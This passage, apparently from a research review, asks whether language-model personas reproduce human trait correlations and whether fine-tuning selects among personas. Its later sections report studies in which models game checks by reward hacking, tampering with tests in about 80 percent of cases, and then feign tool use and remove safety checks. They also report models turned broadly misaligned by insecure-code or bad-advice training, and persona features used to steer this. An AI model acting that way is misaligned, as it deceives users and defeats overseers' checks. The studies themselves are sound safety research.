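Liu and colleagues think that models amplify correlations because they leave out the noise in human answers. People misread questions, lose concentration or answer in a passing mood. Such errors hide part of the relation between two traits. Psychologists correct for this by dividing by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities, which measure how free of random error their scores are:

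corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

Human reliability averaged 0.75 in Liu and colleagues' data. If both questionnaires have this reliability, correcting for it turns an observed correlation of 0.3 into 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4. A model that reproduced the corrected correlations exactly would have a slope of 1.33, close to Gemini's 1.42. When Liu and colleagues corrected the human correlations, all the models' slopes fell to around 1.0. If they are right, the simulated correlations are closer to people's true correlations than the raw survey correlations are, and a developer could fix the forecast by correcting the survey correlations.

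Hsu and colleagues got a different answer. After correction, their models with 7 billion or more parameters still had slopes between 1.19 and 1.39. But these slopes depend heavily on the choice to treat each of the seven questionnaires as a single scale.

| Human scores used | Pairs | Corrected slopes |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 subscales | 116–120 | 0.62–0.92 |
| 12 subscales with reliability of at least 0.60 | 62–66 | 0.78–1.05 |
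| 9 subscales with reliability of at least 0.70 | 36 | 0.80–1.05 |
| 5 subscales with reliability of at least 0.80 | 10 | 1.22–1.36 |
| Seven whole questionnaires | 21 | 1.19–1.39 |

The researchers trust the last two rows more because their Big Five questionnaire has only two items per trait. Reliability estimates based on two items are often too low, which makes the correction too large. That reasoning is fair, but the last two rows also have problems. One is based on ten pairs, and the other gives the Big Five questionnaire a single score although it measures five separate traits. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that amplification goes beyond what removing noise would produce.

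### A best guess also amplifies

An ordinary linear regression can produce the same effect without psychological insight. Liu and colleagues trained one on the human data, and its slope was 1.55, higher than Gemini's. When they added increasing amounts of random noise to its predictions, the slope fell to 1.12. They read this as support for noise removal. But a regression predicts the average score of people with the same Big Five answers, which leaves out both measurement error and real differences between people that the Big Five do not predict.

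The size of the effect follows from how regression works. In the data used to fit it, a prediction has the same covariance with each input as the real score does. Its standard deviation, however, is smaller by a factor of R, the correlation between predicted and real scores. Therefore

correlation of prediction with input = correlation of real score with input / R.

If R is 0.65, every correlation grows by a factor of 1.54. This happens because the regression gives everyone with the same inputs the same answer, not because it exaggerates how traits go together. A language model may do much the same, especially when researchers record only its most probable answer, as Hsu and colleagues did.

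If this is the only reason for amplification, the forecast is still accurate. In the earlier example, the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.42 because the simulated scores on the second trait have only 1/1.4, or 0.71, of the human standard deviation. A score 0.84 of these smaller standard deviations above average is 0.84 × 0.71 = 0.6 human standard deviations above average, which matches the prediction from the survey. Researchers can't tell from the slope between correlations whether this is happening, so they also have to measure how far the answers move in human units.

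Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real respondents in 28 European countries and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 questions about social attitudes. Among people, the information in the persona accounted for 19 percent of the variance in answers. A model that always gave the best guess based on the persona would produce exactly this much variation between personas. The variation between personas was instead 62 percent of the human variance for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47 percent for GPT-5-mini. In standard deviations, the personas' answers were spread 1.8 and 1.6 times as widely as they should have been. Noise in the human answers cannot explain this excess, because it adds to the variance that the persona fails to predict.

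Amplification on this scale would make a forecast from human data too small, but it does not appear everywhere. According to *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated respondents to the World Values Survey kept only about 24 percent of the human standard deviation. A model's answers can therefore vary too little overall and still depend too strongly on the persona.

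### Stereotypes and post-training

Models might also exaggerate correlations because they simulate types of people rather than individuals. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested this idea on American political opinions. Political scientists have long known that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that only the most engaged hold a consistent set of views. Bang, Kim and Min gave three models a person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. In the models' answers, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in people's answers, and party accounted for 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, exaggerated the most, so newer models still have this problem.

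Noise removal cannot fully explain the higher correlations here either. Bang and colleagues adjusted one Qwen model's answers so that each party's overall distribution matched the human one. The simulated people were then only about half as reliable as real people when they answered the same question twice, yet their opinions on unrelated issues were still 1.2 times as correlated as real people's. When the researchers made the answers as consistent as people's, the figure rose to about 1.7, which shows that the model's randomness had been hiding an even stronger tendency for opinions to follow party lines.

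*Tastes without distinction* (2026) reports similar distortions in cultural taste: simulated Americans showed caricatured gender and race differences and outdated class differences. Stereotypes can therefore distort the pattern of group differences as well as their strength.

Models seem to exaggerate the correlations between traits more when personas are built from trait labels. In *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) gave models either transcripts of half-hour interviews with real people or lists of adjectives describing high or low levels of a trait. For GPT-4o, the average absolute correlation between Big Five traits was 0.31 with the interviews and 0.55 with the adjectives, compared with 0.28 in humans. Across all seven models, the averages ranged from 0.31 to 0.45 with interviews and from 0.44 to 0.68 with adjectives.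 Some of the difference is probably because the adjectives put the personas at the extremes, but the results suggest that models exaggerate less when they simulate a specific individual.

Post-training may also contribute. Hsu and colleagues found that instruct models had slopes 0.22 higher on average than their base models. They suggest that training on human preferences and consistent roles might organize traits the base model had already learned, but did not test this. Post-training cannot be the only cause, since the base version of Qwen 14B already had a slope of 1.28. The slopes might also be higher only because instruct models follow the role-play instruction more closely and so answer less randomly.

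These explanations can all be partly true. Noise and best guessing could account for most of the amplification in questionnaires about mood and personality, but clearly not in political opinions. Developers worry about conduct such as cheating and lying, and we can't assume that it resembles mood more than politics in this respect.

### Individual pairs of traits can be badly wrong

A developer usually wants to know about one pair of traits, and an accurate average can hide large errors in particular pairs. When GPT-4o was given interviews, its average correlation between traits was close to the human one, but neuroticism and openness correlated at +0.30 in its simulated people and −0.11 in the real ones. Wang and colleagues also asked about conduct at work, and found that the correlation between agreeableness and misconduct, such as deliberately wasting an employer's materials, was 1.8 times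 as strong in the simulated people (−0.54) as in the real ones (−0.30). The correlation between conscientiousness and helpful conduct was nearly four times as strong (0.45 instead of 0.12).

In Hsu and colleagues' data, the fitted line also had a positive intercept, typically about 0.10, so traits that are unrelated in people tended to go together slightly in the model. With a slope of 1.4 and an intercept of 0.10, a human correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.52, while one of −0.3 becomes only −0.32. The model would therefore exaggerate a positive correlation much more than a negative one of the same size. The researchers note that a general habit of agreeing with questionnaire items could cause this.

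The results get worse when the prompt sets traits directly. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (Feng, Fang and Evans, 2026) used HEXACO, a six-trait questionnaire that measures honesty-humility alongside five traits similar to the Big Five. It told three chat models to act as people with high, low or unspecified levels of each trait, in many combinations. Because the prompts set the traits independently, any correlations between them had to come mainly from the model. The alignment with human data was 0.43 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and only 0.06 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The alignment between two groups of 100 people was 0.56, so DeepSeek was not far below what samples of this size allow.

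Feng and colleagues then used prompts to change one trait at a time and measured how the other five changed, which resembles training a model to strengthen one trait. They compared the direction of the changes with the direction human data would predict, on a scale from −1 (exact opposite) to 1 (perfect match). When the prompt lowered a trait, all three models scored about 0.55. When it raised a trait, GPT-4o-mini scored −0.29, DeepSeek −0.11 and Llama about 0.

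If training worked the same way, human data would be a better guide to the side effects of making a model worse than to those of making it better. This difference might reflect where chat models start. Telling the Llama model to be highly conscientious hardly changed its conscientiousness score, perhaps because its default persona was already about as conscientious as the instruction could make it. When one trait has little room to rise, changes in the others could be mostly accidental.

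Antisocial traits may be especially hard to simulate. *The Personality Trap* (2026) compared generated personas' scores on two personality questionnaires. Extraversion and neuroticism scores agreed well. Psychoticism, a trait that covers hostility and lack of concern for others, should correlate with low agreeableness, but the correlation was weak, and in one model it was reversed. The psychoticism scale is also known to be unreliable in people, which may partly explain the result.

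### What a persona in the prompt leaves out

Nearly all of this evidence consists of answers to questionnaire items rather than observed behavior. Even the data on misconduct at work are self-reports by simulated people. A few studies go further. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) had models write life stories from real people's trait profiles, and features of the stories' content correlated with how real people behaved in conversation. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) induced traits by changing a model's activations, then compared its scores on standard tests of ability. In 14 of 19 comparisons, the scores differed in the direction that human psychology would predict. For example, models given high openness did better than those given low openness on seven of eight tests. This shows that an induced trait can affect what a model does,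 but not that a model that cheats is also more likely to lie.

The personas are also fixed, so the correlations mostly describe stable differences between people, as with the simulated Reddit users.

Finally, the researchers decide who is in the population. In the studies by Liu and Hsu, every simulated person starts with a real person's answers, so the mix of people comes from a human sample. The experiments test whether a model draws the right conclusions about a person who has been described to it. They do not show which combinations of traits appear when a base model continues a document without such a description.

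A base model might write as far more cheats than there are in the real population. This would matter less if, at every level of cheating, its personas lied as much on average as people who cheat that much. Training that selects personas only by how much they cheat would then raise lying by the amount that human data predict. But a model may have learned from psychology articles that cheats tend to lie, and still write stories in which many cheats are honest. To find out, researchers would need to let a base model continue many ordinary documents, then measure how traits combine in the characters and authors it produces.

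## Does the model learn how people differ, or how people describe each other?

A language model can learn that cheats tend to lie by training on documents in which the same person does both. It can also learn this from gossip, character references and novels, whose authors may simply believe that cheats are liars. The source matters only if that belief is wrong. The model's personas may then combine traits the way people imagine they do, and a developer who relied on careful records of human behaviour would make bad forecasts.

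Psychologists call a person's beliefs about which traits go together an implicit personality theory. For example, someone who hears that a new colleague is warm will probably expect her to be generous too. People share many of these expectations, and the shared pattern is the implicit personality structure. Since people write with these expectations in mind, the training text must contain a great deal of this structure.

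### Why ratings of different traits go together

Most human data on trait correlations come from ratings, in which people judge themselves or others. *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five reasons why two ratings might correlate. Only two involve a connection between the characteristics themselves. The same cause may produce both characteristics, as when a brain injury causes headaches and dizziness, or one may lead to the other, as when someone who gets into fights keeps losing jobs.

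The other three reasons come from the words or the rater. "Punctual" and "reliable" partly mean the same thing, so a person who is always late scores low on both. Some raters agree with almost any statement, which raises all the scores they give. And raters who like someone tend to rate that person well on everything, which is called the halo effect. A friend may call Tom joyful and not jealous, while an enemy says the opposite, although neither has any evidence about his jealousy.

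Leising and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Pettersson and colleagues separated the conduct a word describes from how favorable the word is. People described themselves using 30 sets of four words, such as "assertive", "overbearing", "modest" and "submissive". "Assertive" and "overbearing" describe similar conduct, as do "modest" and "submissive", but only the first word in each pair is a compliment. A general factor in the answers grouped the compliments together, including near opposites such as "assertive" and "modest".

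In another 2012 study, by Chang and colleagues, ratings of different personality traits across 45 samples correlated at 0.16 when the same acquaintance made both and at 0.04 when two different acquaintances made one each. Some of the drop may reflect real differences in behavior, because acquaintances see a person in different situations, but much of the correlation between broad traits seems to come from the rater.

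A document usually has one author, who describes a character's honesty, temper and intelligence together. A model trained on such documents would therefore learn correlations between traits like those in a single acquaintance's ratings, including the halo effect.

### The systematic distortion hypothesis

The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade went further in papers from 1979 and 1980. According to their systematic distortion hypothesis, people who rate others from memory confuse traits with similar meanings with traits that occur together. Romer and Revelle (1984) summarize the evidence in *Personality Traits* before criticizing it.

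Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed seven studies in which observers recorded people's behaviour as it happened and rated the same people later. Each study provides two tables of correlations between kinds of behaviour, one from the records and one from the ratings. A third table contains people's judgments of how similar the kinds of behaviour are in meaning. On average, the ratings table correlated with the meaning table at 0.75, but the records table correlated with it at only 0.26. The records and ratings tables correlated with each other at about 0.25. Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that people differ in stable ways but denied that those differences are organized into the traits that raters report.

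A 1931 study by the psychologist Newcomb shows how large the gap between people's behaviour and others' descriptions of it can be. Observers at a summer camp recorded the behaviour of 30 boys, including several signs of extraversion, and later rated the boys on the same behaviours.

| Pair of behaviours | Correlation in records | Correlation in later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Boasts of past exploits; loudly expresses delight or disapproval | 0.52 | 0.67 |
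| Chats freely with counsellors; talks a lot at the table | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Loudly expresses delight or disapproval; talks a lot at the table | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Loudly expresses delight or disapproval; how he spends the quiet hour | −0.14 | 0.88 |

Across all ten pairs of the five behaviours that Romer and Revelle reprint, the correlation averaged 0.16 in the records and 0.76 in the ratings. Newcomb also noticed that raters agreed almost as well about behaviours that at most one of them had seen, such as bed-making, as about behaviours that many had seen (0.64 versus 0.71). He concluded that the ratings were untrustworthy. Romer and Revelle answer that inferring unseen behaviour from seen behaviour is sensible if people are fairly consistent.

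### Replies from personality psychologists

Romer and Revelle's main objection is that observers in these studies usually put each act into a single category. An act that was both dominant and extraverted was then counted as only one or the other, which made the two traits look unrelated or even opposed.

They illustrate this with eight categories arranged in a circle, with similar categories such as "dominant" and "extraverted" next to each other and opposites such as "dominant" and "submissive" across from each other. An observer sees eight acts, one typical of each category. If the observer records a 1 for the category that fits each act best and a 0 for the rest, every pair of categories correlates at −1/7, or −0.14, including neighbours. If the observer instead scores each act on all eight categories, from 2 for the best fit to −2 for the worst, "dominant" and "extraverted" correlate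 at 8/12, or 0.67.

In an experiment, eight graduate students read 32 sentences about eight invented men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Half the students assigned each sentence to one of eight categories, and half scored it on all eight. Afterwards, all the students rated the men from memory. The table shows how closely the correlations at each stage matched those at the other stages and the meanings of the words.

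| How students recorded the sentences | Records and meaning | Memory and meaning | Records and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category each | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Scores on all eight | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.91 |

Only the first row looks like systematic distortion, so the method of recording can make memory look distorted. But the experiment could not have shown that traits are an illusion, because Romer and Revelle had given each man a consistent character, and the sentences already contained trait words.

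Two studies from 1987 tested the objection on real behaviour. In *Retrospective estimates of act frequencies*, researchers filmed eight groups of six men discussing controversial topics. Five judges watched each whole discussion and then estimated how often each man had shown each of 16 kinds of behaviour. Four other judges coded every act as they saw it. Two assigned it to a single category, and two rated how typical it was of all 16. The typicality ratings produced correlations between categories much closer to those in the five judges' estimates. On this account, raters mostly report a real overlap, because one act can be an example of several kinds of behaviour.

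*Fact and fiction in implicit personality theory* (1987) compared recorded behaviour in such discussions with judges' estimates of how likely a person who does one thing is to do another. The pattern of the estimates accurately matched the correlations in the recorded behaviour, but the judges did not allow properly for how common each behaviour was. For example, a judge could know that people who interrupt shout more than others do, but still greatly overestimate the share of interrupters who shout.

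Raters' assumptions about which traits go together can bias their ratings. In *Correlational bias in observer ratings*, Berman and Kenny (1976) gave raters information about other people, knowing how strongly the traits in it were actually correlated. The raters' assumptions biased their ratings by about the same amount whatever the actual correlation was. The bias appeared even in ratings made immediately, so scoring acts on the spot does not guarantee an unbiased record. Romer and Revelle accept that bias can enter at any stage but think it is usually too small to make ratings invalid.

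Replies to the hypothesis make its strong version hard to defend. Raters capture much of the real pattern, and shared expectations about character are often right. But when two traits correlate because they overlap, with the same act counting toward both, a developer can infer little about separate acts on separate occasions. If a chatbot insults a user with a false accusation, for example, the reply counts as both hostile and dishonest. An evaluator who scores the same replies for both traits will see both scores rise, even if the model's other statements are as truthful as before.

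### Finding trait structure in words

Personality psychology itself started from language. According to the lexical hypothesis, people develop words for the important differences between them, so a dictionary is a good place to look for traits. In 1936, Allport and Odbert listed about 18,000 English terms for describing people. Over the next half century, researchers statistically analyzed ratings of people on such words, which led to the Big Five.

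Language models let researchers study trait words without asking anyone to rate a person. Cutler and Condon (2022) looked for personality structure this way in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* and found that similarities between trait words in a model resembled those in human data. Suh and colleagues (2024) took the probabilities that a model gave to trait adjectives as the next word and applied singular value decomposition, which summarizes a large table of numbers by a few underlying dimensions. They recovered factors corresponding to the Big Five.

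These results are consistent with both sides of the older debate. If vocabulary reflects real differences between people, a model can discover those differences by reading. But Shweder and D'Andrade argued that one can get the familiar traits from the meanings of words, without observing anybody. Researchers can't separate the two possibilities just by knowing which words a model treats as similar.

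### Comparing a model with 77 million ratings

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, studied what happens inside a model when it acts out a trait. Their human data came from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters they know on scales such as cowardly to brave. The November 2023 release contains 77.4 million ratings by 3.4 million raters, covering 2,125 characters and 499 scales. The researchers dropped scales for attributes such as age, looks and occupation, and those on which few characters scored near the ends. They kept 2,000 characters and, after further checks on the model's side, 385 traits.

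The closeness of two traits is the correlation between characters' average ratings on them. Two traits are close if characters who score high on one also score high on the other. The table of these correlations is very reliable. Tables computed from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.998.

They built the matching table from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about 7 billion parameters. To study cunning, for instance, they told the model it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning, and asked what it would do in a given situation. For each end of each scale, they combined ten situations with five characters and ran each combination three times, which gave 150 answers. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, filtered out answers that did not clearly express the intended trait. Four people checked a sample, and their majority view matched the intended trait in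 79 percent of the answers the filter had kept.

Like Hsu and colleagues, the researchers defined each scale's trait direction as the average difference in activations between the two ends of the scale. They then correlated all 73,920 pairs of directions to compare with the human table.

The two tables correlated at 0.77. For a typical trait, the model's correlations with the other traits matched the human ones at 0.80. Agreement was highest for scales with an obvious meaning in behaviour, such as empath to psychopath (0.92), and absent for some vague or narrow ones, such as Coke to Pepsi (0.10) and activist to nonpartisan (−0.14).

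Two main axes accounted for 59 percent of the variation among the trait directions. The first, competence, accounted for 37 percent and separated traits such as knowledgeable and diligent from ignorant and lazy. The second, warmth, accounted for 22 percent and separated traits such as kind and forgiving from cruel and vengeful. Rosenberg and colleagues found very similar axes in 1968 when they analysed people's judgments of trait words. Having both axes lets the model represent someone who is competent but cruel, or kind but incompetent, which it couldn't do if it had learned only a halo, a single axis from good to bad.

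### Testing the directions on dialogue

Geng and colleagues then checked whether the directions work on text that the model did not write. They took lines from Wikiquote, an online collection of quotations, spoken by 256 characters they had not used to find the directions. They fed each character's lines to the model and measured how closely its activations matched each trait direction. This gave each character a personality profile, which they compared with the quiz ratings.

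For the median character, the profile and the ratings correlated at 0.33 over all 385 traits and at 0.40 over the 195 traits on which the model and the human table had agreed best. The correlation for Michael Corleone of *The Godfather* was 0.77. About 7 percent of characters had negative correlations on those 195 traits, and the examples suggest that their way of speaking gave a misleading impression of them. Little John, Robin Hood's loyal companion, speaks bluntly, so his lines made him look cold and selfish (−0.51). Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious, and the confident speech of Denny Crane, a declining lawyer in *Boston Legal*, made him look precise.

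These failures show that the method measures how characters talk, which may differ from how they behave. They also make it less likely that the model recognized famous quotations and recalled each character's reputation, since Little John is known for his warmth.

A method that produced the same average profile for every character could also pass the statistical test. The researchers estimated chance performance by shuffling the traits, but they did not match one character's lines with another character's ratings. If most fictional characters have broadly similar ratings, the average profile would beat the shuffled traits. The researchers show good matches for both heroes and villains, which suggests that the profiles do differ, but swapping the characters would measure how much.

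### How much of the match comes from the prompts?

The character names create a more serious problem. For each end of a scale, Geng and colleagues chose the five characters with the most extreme ratings in the quiz. If people rate the same characters as cunning and cruel, the model plays some of the same characters for both traits. Its directions for cunning and cruelty will then look alike partly because the researchers used human ratings to choose the roles. Only 877 different characters filled the 3,850 places, so each appeared more than four times on average.

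A version of the experiment without names removes this problem. On the 220 traits that worked with every type of prompt, the correlation with the human table was 0.64 without names and 0.78 with them. The 0.64 is better evidence of what the model had learned for itself, but it leaves out many of the traits that matter most for alignment, because the model often wouldn't act out the bad end of a scale without a character to play. This caused 18 of the 54 morally loaded scales to fail.

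Overlap in word meanings might explain some of what remains. If "kind" and "caring" mean nearly the same thing, any model that knows English will have similar directions for them. Geng and colleagues grouped traits that correlated at 0.8 or more in the human ratings, positively or negatively, and ignored all pairs within a group. The match fell only from 0.77 to 0.71. This control removes near-synonyms but not partial ones, such as "punctual" and "reliable", which can account for much of the remaining pattern.

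Two other studies, by Liu and colleagues and by Hsu and colleagues, controlled for wording more directly. Similar wording did not fully explain the results of either study (see the previous section). In Hsu's study, controlling for it lowered the match between trait directions and human data by less than 0.03 in every model, including the one with a match of 0.66 before the control.

Models have therefore learned more than which words have similar meanings, but they may not have learned how people behave. A model could absorb from novels the belief that attractive people are intelligent, whether or not it is true. Because that belief does not depend on the two words having similar meanings, controlling for word similarity does not separate such stereotypes from real correlations.

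The human data also can't separate how people differ from how they describe each other. Geng and colleagues' table describes impressions of fictional characters, and the researchers say clearly that it does not measure anyone's true dispositions. Liu's and Hsu's participants described themselves, so their answers also reflect their self-image. All three studies compare a model with some form of human judgment.

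Hsu and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, and its trait directions matched the students' self-reports at 0.42, well below the 0.64 that Geng and colleagues found even without character names. This hints that the same model may fit shared impressions of characters better than it fits real students, but the studies also used different languages, traits and prompts.

Geng and colleagues conclude that the structure is latent in language and expect other models to learn it too. But they tested only one chat model. Hsu and colleagues found almost no such geometry in base models, though this may be only because base models drift out of character. Geng and colleagues also did not change the activations to see whether behaviour changed, so the directions may match human impressions without affecting what the model does.

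### Which human data should a developer use?

If a model has learned implicit personality structure, a developer should base forecasts on ratings from a single observer, impressions of fictional characters and surveys of stereotypes, without correcting for the halo effect. Careful psychologists try to avoid such data. If the model has learned how people actually behave, the developer should use records of separate acts, or at least ratings of different traits by different people. In Chang's data, the choice changes the typical correlation between broad traits by a factor of four.

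The two sources will often agree about the direction, as the 1987 studies suggest. Cases where they disagree, such as Newcomb's boys, are the useful ones. Raters judged that boys who loudly expressed delight or disapproval spent the quiet hour in a similar spirit, with a correlation of 0.88. In the records, the correlation was −0.14. With only 30 boys, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.2, but not near 0.88. Romer and Revelle attribute the gap to recording one category at a time. That explanation works less well here than for behaviours that compete for the same moment, because an outburst at dinner does not stop an observer from recording what happens in the quiet hour. Sparse records better explain some of the gap, since random error pulls correlations towards zero.

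Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on stories about boys at camp who are one standard deviation louder than average in their delight and disapproval. The stories never mention a quiet hour, and the model is then asked to write about one. Suppose also that training only selects among personas. If the personas' traits correlate as raters think they do, the boys' quiet-hour scores should rise by 0.88 standard deviations. If the traits correlate as they do in the records, the scores should barely change or fall slightly. The developer would have to count specific acts, such as how often a boy talks, because a judge who rated the whole story could reintroduce the halo effect.

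Pettersson's words suggest a test closer to alignment. If the personas follow the meanings of the words, training a model to be assertive should make it less modest. If they follow the halo, training it on admirable assertiveness should make it more modest, and training it on overbearing conduct should make it less modest. In that case, what spreads could depend more on whether people approve of the conduct in the training data than on what the conduct is.

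The answer may also depend on the kind of document. A forum argument shows how its participants behave, while a novel shows how its author thinks people behave. A good predictor of text would learn both patterns and use whichever fits the document. The developer could run the camp experiment twice, once with stories and once with plain logs of what each boy did, to see whether forecasts from ratings work for the stories and forecasts from records work for the logs.

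## Does training choose among personas, so that correlated traits come along?

The forecasts about the boys at camp and the reply to Molenaar's objection both depend on the assumption that training only selects among personas. Neither holds if training mainly changes the personas themselves.

### Training examples as clues about a character

In the strictest version of the selection idea, which Marks and colleagues call "fine-tuning = conditioning", training works roughly like Bayes' rule. The model starts with a probability for each character the Assistant might be. Each training example multiplies that probability by the chance that the character would have produced the example, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

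Suppose the Assistant could be an honest, a careless or a malicious programmer. In a training example, a user asks for ordinary code, and the answer contains an unrequested security hole.

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of writing this answer | Product | After one example | After three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.24 | 0.0002 |
| Careless | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
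| Malicious | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.012 | 0.32 | 0.87 |

The products add up to 0.037, so the malicious character's probability after one example is 0.012 / 0.037, or 0.32. Carelessness is still more likely, because careless programmers started out four times as common. But each further example triples the odds of malice over carelessness, so by the third example malice is much more likely.

Training that selects a character selects its other traits too. If the three characters lie to users in 2, 5 and 50 percent of conversations, the expected rate of lying rises from 3 percent before training to 19 percent after one example and 44 percent after three, even though no example contained a lie and no character became less honest. The calculation uses only differences between characters, so it doesn't depend on how an honest programmer would change after starting to write insecure code.

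Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a security class. All three characters would comply with the same probability, say 0.95. Multiplying every row by 0.95 and dividing by the total leaves the probabilities unchanged. Strict conditioning therefore predicts that the same code will change the Assistant's character if nobody requested it, but not if somebody did.

### Emergent misalignment

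Betley and colleagues ran almost exactly this test in 2025 and named the result emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the Assistant supplied vulnerable code without mentioning the flaws. The model then sometimes praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of the model's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

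The contrast is weaker in smaller models. Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each dataset. At the first training step, the insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7 percent more strongly than the educational version did. But by the end of training, the educational models gave misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5 to 8.0 percent, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for the insecure-code models).

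Other experiments changed what the training answers suggest about whoever wrote them. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, used questions about health, careers and car maintenance. They fine-tuned some models on wrong advice and others on answers from a model instructed to be evil. In both models they tested, the evil answers caused much more misalignment than the wrong advice, which caused almost none. Conditioning predicts this result, but the content of the evil answers was probably also more harmful, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of character.

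False statements offer a cleaner test, because a false statement is evidence of dishonesty only if the speaker knows it is false. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels by how wrong they were. For mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent after training on the mildest errors to over 60 percent after training on the worst.

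The researchers then taught the model false versions of 12 recent news events, one at a time, using two kinds of dataset. For the first, they instructed a model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. For the second, they gave the model a detailed story in which the false version was true. They removed the instructions and the story before fine-tuning, so the final model saw only the resulting conversations. For 11 of the 12 events, the story-based dataset caused less misalignment than the instructed falsehoods. Within each kind of dataset, misalignment was also higher when the fine-tuned model's activations still favoured the true version, with a correlation of 0.96 across events for the instructed falsehoods.

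Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to the conflict between what the model states and what it internally represents as true. Someone who thinks training selects among personas could reply that the same conflict separates liars from people who are merely mistaken. Both explanations fit the data.

### What happens when a model learns to cheat?

The developer who accidentally rewarded cheating on programming exercises encountered what researchers call reward hacking. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which emergent misalignment followed reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that companies use for real products.

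*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the full paper behind OpenAI's summary, describes a smaller experiment on the same question. The experiment compared two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family, trained on the same programming tasks but with different graders. One copy's grader did not detect when the model tampered with the tests, and by the end of training that copy cheated about 80 percent of the time. The other copy had a stricter grader and almost never cheated.

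Both copies scored 0 percent on the researchers' main test of misalignment, which measures malicious intent and promotion of illegal or unethical acts. But the copy that cheated was more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have, and to remove safety checks when doing so helped with its task. GPT-4o changed in the same ways after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of cheating.

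So the developer should expect a model that cheats to deceive its users more, at least in some situations. Selection would explain this well if the training had favoured a persona who is dishonest but not cruel. There is also a simpler explanation. Tampering with a test and pretending to have used a tool are both ways to look successful without being successful, and the model may have learned that habit directly. (A later section discusses models that seek reward.)

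### Persona features and persona vectors

If training selects existing personas, a fine-tuned model should show more activity in parts that already represented bad characters. Wang and colleagues looked for this by splitting GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They based the features on pretraining text to capture what the model learned before post-training. They found the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened each one to see how the model's answers changed.

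The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. In the main comparison, its activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one.

Several of the other influential features concern sarcasm and satire, and how active they were depended on the kind of bad advice. Training on absurdly wrong advice, such as never seeing a doctor, mainly activated features for sarcasm. Training on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement, and the resulting models were less likely to give satirical answers or recommend crimes. Conditioning predicts differences like these, because absurd advice suggests that the speaker is joking, while plausible bad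 advice suggests that the speaker is hiding something.

Training with rewards gave similar results, even though a reward is only a number and gives the model no villain's writing to imitate. Versions of o3-mini rewarded for bad advice became misaligned, and their written reasoning sometimes mentioned characters such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT".

In 2025, Chen and colleagues developed a related tool called persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. A model's activations shift along these directions both when a prompt asks for the trait and when fine-tuning produces it. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that training works like conditioning on a prompt. But the vectors miss some important differences. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured their two false-news datasets with eight persona vectors. Both datasets scored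 higher than true news on dishonesty and manipulativeness by similar amounts, even though one caused more misalignment.

Nadaf tested selection against a rival explanation, in which broad misalignment is a by-product of many small adjustments that also affect unrelated behaviour. He had the original Qwen model process the same answers under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions that were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

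Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the experiment can't show that the directions matter specifically for the spread to other subjects. Another of Nadaf's results is better evidence for selection. Dividing a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects caused more broad misalignment than he could explain by combining separately trained models or by the variety of the data. Someone who gives bad medical advice may only be ignorant of medicine, but ignorance is a less convincing explanation when someone gives bad advice about several subjects.

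### Inoculation prompting

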